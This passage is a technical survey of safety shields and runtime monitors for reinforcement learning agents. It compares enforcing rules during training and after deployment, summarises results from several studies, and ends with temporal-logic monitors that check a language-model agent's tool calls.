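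Verifiers often find failures that tests miss. For *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the best five for each task. In Particle World, where the agent moves around obstacles to a target, none of the five collided in 100 random trials. Yet for every one of these agents, a verifier found inputs that would lead the agent to hit a wall.

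The trial results are consistent with the verifier's. In another measurement, the same five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these rates are per episode, even the worst agent had more than a 50% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

A verifier can also report failures that never occur in practice, because a region may contain inputs that no run produces. This particularly affects policies with an internal memory. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that sampling memory states uniformly greatly overstates the violation rate, since most of the sampled states don't correspond to any possible history. Its method trains a classifier to filter out those states.

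### Logging violations in use

The third kind of check keeps a monitor running after deployment and stores its verdicts in a log. The log reflects real conditions and requires no model. The robot in He and colleagues' study collided in 8% of 500 real-world trials, which neither its simulated collision rate nor its verified safety rate had predicted.

A log depends on the labelling function, so if a robot's sensors miss a light scrape, the log won't show it. The 3/n rule works for logged episodes too, but only while the policy and its surroundings stay the same. If engineers retrain the agent or move it to another building, they have to start counting episodes again.

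### Rejecting, retraining or repairing the policy

The simplest response to a failed check is to reject the policy and train another. This may never succeed if the policy must be safe on every possible input. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of trained agents with nearly perfect test results, and none met that standard.

The engineer can also continue training the agent on the counterexamples. But each update changes the whole network, so fixing one failure can introduce others, and the engineer has to verify the policy again after every round.

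Policy repair aims to change only the decisions that cause the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each. Suppose the brakes are reliable and the policy accelerates at (6, 2). Multi-step verification shows that the car then passes through (3, 3) and (1, 2) and hits the wall. ReachECO looks for a different action at (1, 2) and then at (3, 3), but finds none that avoids the crash. At (6, 2), holding and braking both avoid the crash, so ReachECO changes the action there and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

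Fixing two failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver then looks for one set of actions that fixes both, and if there isn't one, the software goes further back. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. It returns either "unknown" or a controller that is safe within the model, for a set number of steps or forever.

They compared repair with retraining on adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead. The table gives averages over five controllers. The "losing states" are those outside the winning region.

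| Method | Extra information | Verified safe | Time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | All losing states | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining, same type of controller | All losing states | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining, standard neural network | All losing states | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| ReachECO | Full braking as the one alternative to try | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Further reinforcement learning | None | No | 47 s | 41% |

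The repaired controllers also had a higher average reward, 3,861 instead of 2,434. In a second task, a controller had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps and could not certify it. ReachECO made the controller certifiable by changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. The simulated runs had rarely visited some of these cells, so the violation may be real but rare, or it may appear only because the verifier's bounds are too wide.

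All three tasks in the paper have few dimensions, and the search becomes expensive if the fatal decision comes many steps before the crash.

### Shielding only where verification failed

If nobody can make the policy safe in every state, a shield can override unsafe actions in the remaining states. But a shield that checks every action may be too slow for a robot. Corsi and colleagues' shields contained 1,000 LTL formulas for each task, and in Particle World they made the agent's decisions take 31 to 40 times as long. The shields overrode at most 11% of the actions, so most checks left the action unchanged.

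Verification-guided shielding switches the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the policy safe. It has five steps:

1. A sampling tool called ε-ProVe splits the space of inputs into regions that look safe and regions that contain failures.
2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per agent in Particle World. The merged regions include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
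4. The software can also condense the unsafe regions into a short logical formula. The researchers left this step out of their timings because it made the agent slightly slower.
5. While the agent runs, the software checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and calls the shield only if it does.

In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot has to find a target using only its own sensors. The table gives the range across five agents for each task.

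| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with the guided shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Slowdown with the guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

The saving was substantial, but in Particle World the agent still took at least 13 times as long as without a shield. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent, but it is done only once, before deployment. For Mapless Navigation the researchers skipped step 2 to save time, so those results have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee.

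Switching the shield off is safe only if the verified property rules out every action the shield would have blocked, including those that make a later collision unavoidable.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the method to policies that are too large to verify. Its system, FEARL, splits the policy in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action from this list and the safety sensor readings. The verifier checks only the small network, and requires it to act safely for every possible list, so even a serious misreading of the image can't invalidate the result.

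In three simulated settings, with four versions of the system, the verifier certified between 79% and 99% of the input space. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, and violations fell from as much as 2.7% to zero. The shield also lowered one version's success rate from 80% to 68%.

FEARL also relies on ε-ProVe, so some of the space it certifies may be unsafe. With 99.99% confidence, that share is at most 0.5%. The agent may spend a larger share of its steps in unsafe parts, because it doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If it visits some inputs ten times as often as it would if its visits were spread evenly, the paper's bound allows violations in about 4% of steps in the setting where 79% of the space is certified.

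On a real robot, FEARL completed 18 runs without a collision, but it collided in 28% of runs with the shield off. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but those 18 runs alone are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

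## What changes when the rule is enforced in training rather than added afterwards?

A designer can switch on a shield during training, in use, or both. The timing affects both how often the agent crashes during training and what it learns, because the agent adapts to its environment and a shield changes how that environment responds. Adding or removing the shield after training therefore puts the agent in conditions it has not practised.

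| Regime | Violations during learning | Guarantee in use | Reward in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded in training and use | None, if the shield's model is correct | The agent keeps the rule, if the model is correct | Up to the best that any safe policy can earn |
| Shielded in training only | None, if the shield's model is correct | None | May collapse, especially if training did not penalise corrections |
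| Trained freely, shielded in use | Fall on whatever the agent trains on: a simulator, a robot or the people near it | The agent keeps the rule, if the model is correct | Often somewhat lower, because the shield interrupts the policy |
| Trained freely, only checked | Fall on whatever the agent trains on | Only what the check established | Not reduced by a shield, but the policy may earn it by breaking the rule |

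Most experiments on this question come from control engineering, where researchers call the shield a safety filter or runtime assurance. Their shields usually work directly on continuous states rather than on an abstraction of them, and their rules are mostly invariants, such as limits on position and speed.

### One drone under all four regimes

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone with PPO to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Their shield plans 20 steps ahead and changes an action only as much as needed to keep a safe plan available. Some agents trained with the shield and received a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. Others trained without the shield, some of them with a fixed penalty for each violation. The researchers tested every agent with and without the shield.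 The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Return with the shield in use | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Free, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Free, penalty of 1 per violation | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Shielded, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Shielded, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
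| Shielded, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

With the shield in use, no agent broke a limit. Without it, all of them did. (The 0.2% during shielded training arose because the researchers let the shield exceed the limits slightly when it could not find a plan within them.)

The freely trained agents lost between 8 and 22 points when the researchers added the shield. Part of that loss comes from the rule itself, because the figure of eight extends slightly beyond the position limits and an agent can follow it exactly only by breaking them. Comparing only agents that fly with the shield gives a fairer measure of the effect of adding it late. Free training scored 200 without a penalty and 210 with a well-chosen one, while the best shielded training scored 214. These gaps are no larger than the spread between test flights, which was 14 to 17 points.

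Removing the shield did far more damage, cutting the highest-scoring agent's return from 214 to 31. A correction weight of 10 prevented this drop but not the violations.

Adding the shield only after training lowered the return more on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. The agent trained without the shield or a violation penalty scored 264, compared with 316 for the best agent trained with the shield. A violation penalty of 1 raised the score of the agent trained without the shield to 312.

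The comparison favours the shielded agents in one respect, because their training episodes began only in states that the shield could keep safe, while the others could start in states where a violation was already unavoidable. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, warn about such differences. When they reran published comparisons with matched starting states, treatment of crashes and tuning, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

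### Keeping the same shield in training and use

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not reduce reward in the long run. The result applies to a perfect shield, which changes an action if and only if the action could take the agent out of the winning region. Such a shield makes every policy safe and, like the car's shield with an exact abstraction, leaves every safe policy available. The best return with the shield therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, so an agent that comes within ε of the best shielded return is also within ε of the best safe return.

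The theorem also applies to continuous environments, unlike the earlier convergence result of Alshiekh and colleagues. It covers the policy and the shield together, so it guarantees nothing about the policy alone. *RECREG* uses one shielded policy for both training and deployment.

Nobody can compute a perfect shield for most robots. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at about six continuous dimensions, and their test robot had more than 40 inputs. They therefore trained a fallback policy and built two approximate shields from it. The first simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and permitted the action only if the robot could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two unshielded algorithms did.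 With either shield, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unshielded algorithms.

### Why an agent comes to depend on its shield

In the car example, the only safe action at (2, 2) is to brake. If the agent proposes to hold or accelerate, a post-shield brakes anyway and the car rolls to (1, 1). All three proposals earn the same reward, so an agent that learns from its proposals has no reason to prefer braking. If the shield is then removed and the agent breaks the tie at random, it hits the wall two times in three. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries the other two actions, so it may know nothing about what they do.

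A penalty for corrections breaks the tie. Hamilton and colleagues measured its effect by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking tasks, the rule was mainly a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. The table shows results for one set of PPO agents on the two-dimensional docking task, tested without a shield and averaged over ten training runs.

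| Training | Steps over the speed limit per episode | Successful dockings |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 132 | 47% |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 1.1 | 68% |
| Shield, no penalty | 155 | 83% |
| Shield, penalty for corrections | 1.2 | 89% |

The shield helped the agents learn to dock, but only the penalty taught them the speed limit.

A penalty doesn't always prevent dependence on the shield. With another type of shield, penalised agents docked in 73% of episodes with the shield and 46% without it. In the three-dimensional version, they docked in 89% with it and 92% without it. Agents trained the same way but with different random seeds also differed, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that chance partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent.

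Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train policies that could do without a shield. Their shield limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance. If the limit is 0.5 metres per second for each metre, for example, a robot 4 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second. They tested simulated robots on 1,000 random obstacle layouts:

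| Training | Success with the shield | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Shield and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with the shield alone did worse without it than an agent trained with no special safety measures. The agent trained with both the shield and the penalty did well, but hardly better than the one trained with the penalty alone. The shield made a clearer difference when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% compared with 87.6%).

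The researchers wanted to remove the shield because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. Their trained humanoid walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without a shield, which shows that such a policy can work. But it failed in 7% of simulated layouts, so it is much less reliable than a correct shield, which provides a guarantee.

### How the learner hears about corrections

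The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues measures dependence differently, by how often the shield still has to correct the agent's actions after training. It compares three methods: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, projecting it onto the closest safe one, and masking unsafe actions in advance. The learner is updated in the four ways described earlier: "naive" and "penalty" use the proposed action, "safe action" uses the executed one, and "both" uses both actions. The table shows the share of steps that the shield corrected in 30 test episodes on the quadrotor task. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, while TD3 and SAC are off-policy.

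| Correction and update | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, naive | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Replacement, penalty | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Replacement, safe action | 86% | 7% | 5% |
| Replacement, both | 41% | 6% | 5% |
| Projection, naive | 47% | 26% | 52% |
| Projection, penalty | 44% | 26% | 49% |
| Projection, safe action | 68% | 28% | 49% |
| Projection, both | 57% | 28% | 49% |

The choice of which action to learn from mattered most for PPO. When it learned from random replacement actions, which its own policy might rarely have chosen, it ended up needing corrections at 86% of steps. The two off-policy algorithms worked well with the same update. These results fit the prediction that on-policy algorithms should learn from the proposed action, and PPO is an exception to the textbook advice to learn from the executed one.

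SAC needed about ten times as many corrections with projection as with replacement. Projection moves an action only to the edge of the safe set. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so one correction tends to lead to another.

The masking figures measure how much the set of safe actions shrank, so they don't belong in the table. Masking gave the highest reward with TD3 and one of the lowest with PPO.

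Without a shield, PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training and earned less reward than their shielded versions. However, a version of PPO that chose from a fixed list of actions learned to fly without violations and earned as much reward as its best shielded counterpart. Training without a shield can therefore produce a safe policy, but on this task it usually didn't. The benchmark never removed a shield after training, so it doesn't show how a policy that needed few corrections would behave without one.

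### Why a late shield costs reward

Suppose the car learned without a shield, and a shield added afterwards brakes whenever the car chooses an unsafe action. The car learned that its best plan from (6, 2) is to accelerate and eventually hit the wall at speed 3.

| State | Agent proposes | Shield's response | Next state | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | Accelerate | Brakes | (5, 1) | 1 |
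| (5, 1) | Accelerate | Permits | (3, 2) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | Hold | Brakes | (2, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | Hold | Permits | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Accelerate | Brakes | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0), forever | Accelerate | Keeps the car parked | (1, 0) | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the return is 4.34 when the shield is added after training. An agent trained with the shield can earn 4.61, the best safe return. If the added shield instead substitutes the safe action that the agent rates highest, the return rises only to 4.44, because the agent's ratings still include points from a future crash that the shield now prevents.

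In the last row, the agent tries to drive into the wall at every step and the shield stops it every time. In a moving system, this conflict can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how abruptly the drone's inputs changed with the shield in use. The figure was 16.4 for the agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty, 7.5 for the best agent trained with a shield, and 3.2 for an agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 but no shield. An agent can therefore also learn from a penalty to keep its distance from the limits.

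*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the performance loss to the principle of minimum interference, under which most post-shields intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action. By then, the remaining safe options may be poor, even if a better route was available several steps earlier.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to add enforcement to a finished controller is the Simplex architecture. A switch chooses between a performance controller, which does the job well but is unverified, and a backup controller, which provably follows the rule but may do the job badly. The engineer has to verify only the backup and the switch, so the performance controller can be any trained policy, or even a human operator.

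Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply this design to LTL safety properties. They start with a set of states in the product of system and monitor from which the backup can keep the rule forever. At each step, the switch works as follows:

1. It asks the performance controller for its next few actions.
2. It simulates these actions together with the monitor.
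3. If the simulated run reaches the backup's set without a violation, the switch carries out the first action and stores the rest.
4. Otherwise, it follows the plan stored at the previous step into the backup's set, and the backup takes over.

The car's backup can be as simple as "keep a parked car parked". At (7, 2), the agent plans to accelerate once and then brake three times. The simulation ends with the car parked at (1, 0), so the switch lets the car accelerate to (4, 3) and stores the three braking actions. If the agent now plans to hold its speed, no later actions can stop the car in time, so the switch rejects the plan and carries out the stored braking actions. As long as the run begins with a valid plan and the model is correct, a valid plan is always stored.

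Unlike a shield, this method doesn't require computing the winning region. But the switch has to simulate several steps ahead before every action, and it may reject a safe action if the performance controller can't supply a safe plan to go with it. In the basic version, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, so the car would remain parked.

Other versions return control to the agent when its next action is safe. They often simulate the proposed action followed by the backup, so the agent doesn't have to supply a plan. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum shield checks up to 100 steps this way. For the car, with full braking as the backup, this test permits the same actions as the shield computed from the winning region, though a weaker backup would permit fewer.

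Abate and colleagues limit the method to safety properties. To guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal, the engineer would essentially have to build a controller that reaches it, which is the work Simplex is meant to avoid.

### Does a shield speed up exploration or narrow it?

A shield saves the agent from spending its training on crashes. How much this speeds up learning depends on whether the reward draws the agent towards danger. In one of Oh and colleagues' two tasks, a robot earned reward for driving fast around a circle enclosed by walls. It learned substantially faster with the simulation-based shield, which kept it from repeatedly hitting the walls. In the other task, the direct route to the goal was often clear, and the shield made less difference to learning speed.

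Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that combining the shield with safe starting states let the drone reach 80% of its final return ten times sooner than standard training. But each training step took about five times as long to compute, which offsets much of the gain in a fast simulator. In the slower, more detailed simulator used for the real drone, the difference was only about 13%.

A shield can also allow bolder strategies. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent chooses both a control input and how long to keep it before acting again. With a shield, the policy needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than without one, and a reward term for stability could not replace the shield. The agent could use long intervals because the shield would catch mistakes, so the policy depends on the shield by design.

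An agent trained with a shield learns nothing directly about the effects of the actions the shield blocks, and sometimes it learns less about the task too. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, SAC failed to improve when it trained with a shield and no penalty. SAC assigns value to actions it hasn't tried, so it may keep proposing blocked actions without ever seeing their effects. PPO reached higher returns sooner with shields that switched to a backup at the last moment than with shields that adjusted actions near the boundary. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of experience that late intervention allows.

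### Do violations matter if they happen in a simulator?

A crash in a simulator damages nothing, which is one reason most reinforcement learning takes place there. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, training without a shield but with a penalty for violations was consistently among the best methods when they tested the policies without a shield. They recommend training with both a shield and a penalty if exploration has to be safe. Exploration in a simulator doesn't have to be safe, so on this view a designer should let the agent crash there and add a Simplex switch before it controls a real machine.

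The argument against adding the shield only after training is that the agent learns from less relevant data. The drone that trained freely without a penalty spent 83% of its steps outside the limits, so it mostly practised for situations that its shield would later prevent. The simulation may also be unrealistic after a crash. Hamilton and colleagues end an episode at a crash because the agent would otherwise also have to learn how best to continue.

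The drone experiments suggest that this problem is real but that a penalty can largely solve it. With a suitable penalty, the freely trained agents came within 2% of the best shielded ones, both in simulation and on the real drone. A designer who plans to use a shield in deployment may therefore lose little by leaving it out of simulated training. However, this evidence comes from one type of drone flying one kind of path. The best penalty was 0.1 in simulation and 1 on the real drone, so finding it takes some trial and error.

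The argument for training without enforcing the rule no longer holds once the agent learns on a physical machine. Policies trained in simulation can perform poorly in the real world, and engineers may respond by continuing the training there. Violations during that training can damage the machine or harm whatever is near it.

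## Do the methods work outside small simulated worlds?

The earlier car examples use whole-number distances, perfect sensors and an empty road. A real vehicle moves continuously, measures its surroundings with errors and delays, and shares the road with others. Researchers have extended shields to handle each of these conditions, but have tested most of the extensions only in simulation. Since late 2025, researchers have also applied temporal rules to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools.

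### Continuous motion

A backward search needs a finite list of states, so the most direct way to handle continuous motion is to divide the distances into cells and treat each cell as one state. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe from every point in the cell.

Suppose distances are in metres and speeds in metres per step. At speed 2, holding is safe from any distance above 3 metres. A cell that runs from 2 to 4 metres contains both safe and unsafe distances, so the shield has to block holding throughout the cell, even at 3.5 metres, where it is safe. Smaller cells reduce this unnecessary blocking, but their number grows quickly. Dividing each of three quantities into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells. Doing the same for the 12 quantities that describe a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation gives a trillion.

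A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more wherever the system can still stay safe. A filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. Each step can use up at most a share α of the remaining margin, so h never drops below zero.

For the original car, a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop short of it, which gives h = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2. Braking leaves h unchanged, so the car always has a permitted action. At (7, 2), h is 5. Holding speed reduces it to 3, and accelerating reduces it to 0. With α = 0.5, the next value must be at least 2.5, so the filter permits holding but blocks accelerating. With α = 1, it permits both, like the shield computed from the winning region.

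The designer has to know how the system moves and find a function that always leaves a permitted action. Distance to the wall alone would not work for the car, because a fast car close to it can't slow down in time. Yang, Werner and colleagues' shield from the previous section was a filter of this kind, but they used it only in simulation and ran their physical humanoid without it.

Model predictive shielding resembles the Simplex switch in the previous section. The software simulates each proposed action, and a backup controller takes over if the simulation can't show that the action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with its own method, which needs neither a backup controller nor a complete model. The simulation-based shield of Oh and colleagues followed the predictive approach, and the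 shield that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used on a real drone also plans ahead.

Rules for continuous systems often compare numbers. A labelling function can turn "distance above 5" into a proposition, but LTL treats propositions as unrelated. Software reasoning about the formula may therefore allow a future in which the distance is above 5 but not above 3. LTL with arithmetic keeps the numbers in the formula and rules out such combinations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses it to find conflicts between rules for language-model agents. While an agent runs, the software only has to evaluate each comparison as true or false and pass the results to an ordinary automaton.

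### Safe sets estimated from data

Without a model of the motion, software can estimate a safe set from recorded transitions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the agent is still in the set after N steps, it can start again, but the risks of successive periods add up.

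The method assumes a linear MDP, in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The chance of staying in the set is then also a weighted sum of these features. The method estimates this chance by least squares, subtracts a margin for error, and works backwards from the last step.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the estimate is cautious, at a chosen confidence level, for a set chosen in advance. The proof doesn't automatically cover a set that the software found by searching the same data, or a shield that keeps updating from that data as the agent learns. They call this version a practical template, which needs a separate argument before anyone can certify it.

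### Partial and late observations

A shield with imperfect sensors can track a belief, which in its simplest form is the set of all states that fit the observations so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe from every state in the set.

Suppose the car's distance sensor can be off by up to one cell, and it reads 7 at speed 2. The true distance is 6, 7 or 8. Accelerating requires 7 cells, so the shield blocks it because the distance might be only 6. The car holds its speed and moves two cells, which leaves 4, 5 or 6. If the sensor now reads 6, the true distance must be 5 or 6, because a distance of 4 would give a reading of at most 5.

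The same action has to be safe in every state the agent might be in. A robot at a fork may know that one branch contains a pit but not which one. Neither turn is safe in both cases, so the shield has to keep the robot away from the fork until it has better information. The backward search has to run on sets of states to find such situations, and 20 states form more than a million sets.

According to Ascari and colleagues, Carr and others extended shields to partial observation in 2023. The navigation shields of Corsi, Mallik and colleagues handled partial observation more simply, by treating everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle.

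Late information also makes the current state uncertain. If the car's position reaches the shield one step late, the shield can calculate the current position from the action taken since, because this car moves predictably. It can't do the same for a pedestrian who may walk one cell per step in any direction. After a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be anywhere within three cells of the reported position, and the shield has to keep the car out of that whole area.

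If the car's commands take effect late, the shield can treat the pending commands as part of the state. With three possible actions and a delay of five steps, this multiplies the number of states by 3⁵, or 243.

### Several agents

A joint shield monitors all agents at once and can check every combination of their actions. But if one robot has 100 possible positions, two robots have 10,000 possible combinations of positions and five have 10 billion. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that joint shields had failed in earlier experiments with just two agents.

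Decentralised shields divide the work, for example by giving each shield one region of the map. This can cause long delays at the borders. If a robot tries to enter a cell in the next region just as another robot leaves it, the first robot's shield has no information that the cell will be free, so it blocks the move.

In the dynamic shielding method of Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge and check their actions jointly. The shields split again when the agents move apart. In simulated tests on six grid maps and two tasks with moving particles, the method earned more reward and needed fewer steps than the alternatives.

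If all the agents gather in one place, the dynamic shields merge back into a single joint shield, and the same computing problem returns. The k-step look-ahead also has to be long enough for the agents to avoid each other. If the designer has no model, the software first learns one from randomly chosen actions. The safety guarantee then holds only with high probability and doesn't cover the period when the agents are collecting this data.

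### Actions that last many steps

Ascari and colleagues apply a shield to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection". The designer writes the rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities, rather than in LTL. In the experiments, the rules amount to an invariant that the agent never enters a cell with a pedestrian or a military zone.

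An option is safe if every step in it is safe. Calculating the probability of this in advance would require a model of where the option leads, so a safety critic learns it from experience. After each step, the critic adjusts its estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option.

The shield makes the agent less likely to choose unsafe options but doesn't block them outright. If two options would be equally likely without the shield and their safety scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent will choose them 90% and 10% of the time. The score also covers only what happens before the option ends, so an option that leaves the agent close to danger can still have a perfect score.

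The researchers tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On one map, the agent was forced to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, so it had to keep its distance from pedestrians. With a critic trained beforehand, it committed 98% fewer violations than an agent whose shield checked single steps. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, it committed 75% fewer. The researchers supplied the four options themselves and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors noise-free.

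### A shield for an imaging satellite

In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) built shields for a simulated satellite that photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes, the agent chooses one of four modes: charging the battery, slowing the reaction wheels, or taking images in mode A or mode B. The reaction wheels spin to turn the satellite. They can gather speed over time, and the satellite has to slow them before they reach their limit.

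The safety rule is

G(not (low_power or fast_wheels)).

The proposition "low_power" is true when the charge is below 20%, and "fast_wheels" is true when the wheels exceed 80% of their maximum speed. The task is to take at least five usable images, alternating between the two modes:

F(A and X F(B and X F(A and X F(B and X F A)))).

Here A means that the satellite takes a usable image in mode A, and B means the same for mode B. Each "X F" means "at some later step". An image is usable only if the target is accessible and the satellite points within 0.008 radians of the right direction while turning at less than 0.002 radians per second.

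The researchers turned the formulas into an automaton that supplies the reward. The agent earns points whenever the automaton moves closer to completing the task. If the agent breaks the safety rule, it loses a point and the episode ends. An earlier scheme rewarded the agent only for completing the task, so it rarely received a reward to learn from. As a result, 38.9% of runs under that scheme ended in spacecraft failure, compared with 1.4% under the new one.

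A detailed spacecraft model can have thousands of variables. For the shield, Reed and colleagues kept only the turning rate, the wheel speed and the stored charge, and divided their possible values into 100 cells. They ran 10,000 simulations for each cell and mode, 4 million in total, with the orientation and other variables set at random, and tallied where the satellite ended up.

A traditional shield, which allows no risk at all, never found a safe action in this model. The researchers therefore built three shields with a tolerance of 5%:

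- The one-step shield permits an action if the chance of breaking the rule at the next step is below 5%.
- The two-step shield also treats a state as unsafe if it offers no permitted action.
- The "Q-optimal" shield sets a threshold on each action's risk, like the shield for the car with unreliable brakes.

None of the three limits the risk of a whole run, because small permitted risks add up.

The researchers tested each combination of training and shield in 1,000 simulated runs of 90 actions. The table gives the results for the Q-optimal shield.

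| Reward during training | Shield in training | Shield in use | Task completed | Safety rule broken | Spacecraft failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Task and safety rule | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Task only | No | Yes | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Task and safety rule | No | Yes | 85.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Task only | Yes | Yes | 63.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
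| Task and safety rule | Yes | Yes | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% |

Adding the shield after training cut violations from 11.7% to 0.4% for the agent that had learned the safety rule through its reward, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by about six percentage points. The two simpler shields gave almost the same results.

Training with the shield hurt performance much more. The agent received no penalty for corrections, so it had little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and the shield replaced more than half of its choices. In successful runs, the shield intervened about 49 times, compared with about four times for the agent trained without it. The drone in the previous section did slightly better when it trained with its shield, but its best training runs included a penalty for corrections.

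The guarantees apply to the 100-cell model, not to the satellite. Each probability in the model is an average over a cell. If a cell covered charges from 20% to 40%, a satellite at 21% would be in more danger than the cell's average. The model also leaves out the wheels' spin directions, but Reed and colleagues think this made the shields more cautious than necessary. The low violation rates fit that view, but the tests ran in Basilisk, the simulator that had supplied the model's probabilities, and the study didn't include a flight test.

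### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent combines a large language model with tools such as a customer database or a payment system. It acts by writing tool calls, such as a request to refund $50 on an order. Each call is one step of the trace, so the operator X refers to the next call, no matter how much time passes before it.

The rule "never issue a refund before verifying identity" becomes

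(not refund) W verified.

The operator W, "weak until", works like U but doesn't require the second condition to ever come true. An agent that verifies nobody and refunds nothing therefore keeps the rule, but would break it if the rule used U.

Supervising software receives each call before the tool does and tries it on a monitor:

| Monitor's state | Call | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
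| Not verified | Refund | Block | Not verified |
| Not verified | Identity check that succeeds | Allow | Verified |
| Not verified | Any other | Allow | Not verified |
| Verified | Any | Allow | Verified |

Looking one step ahead is enough here because the software can always refuse a refund, though it was not enough for the car, which can't stop immediately.

The formula still lets the agent issue refunds to every customer once it has verified one of them. To prevent this, the rule has to match the verified person to the owner of the order, which ordinary LTL propositions can't do for an unlimited number of customers.

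*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule language close to first-order LTL, which extends LTL with formulas that can refer to data such as names and amounts. One rule requires that, before the agent opens an order, an earlier lookup has returned the user who owns it. The paper's system, Agent-C, passes each proposed call to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver determines whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with the new call added. If it couldn't, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

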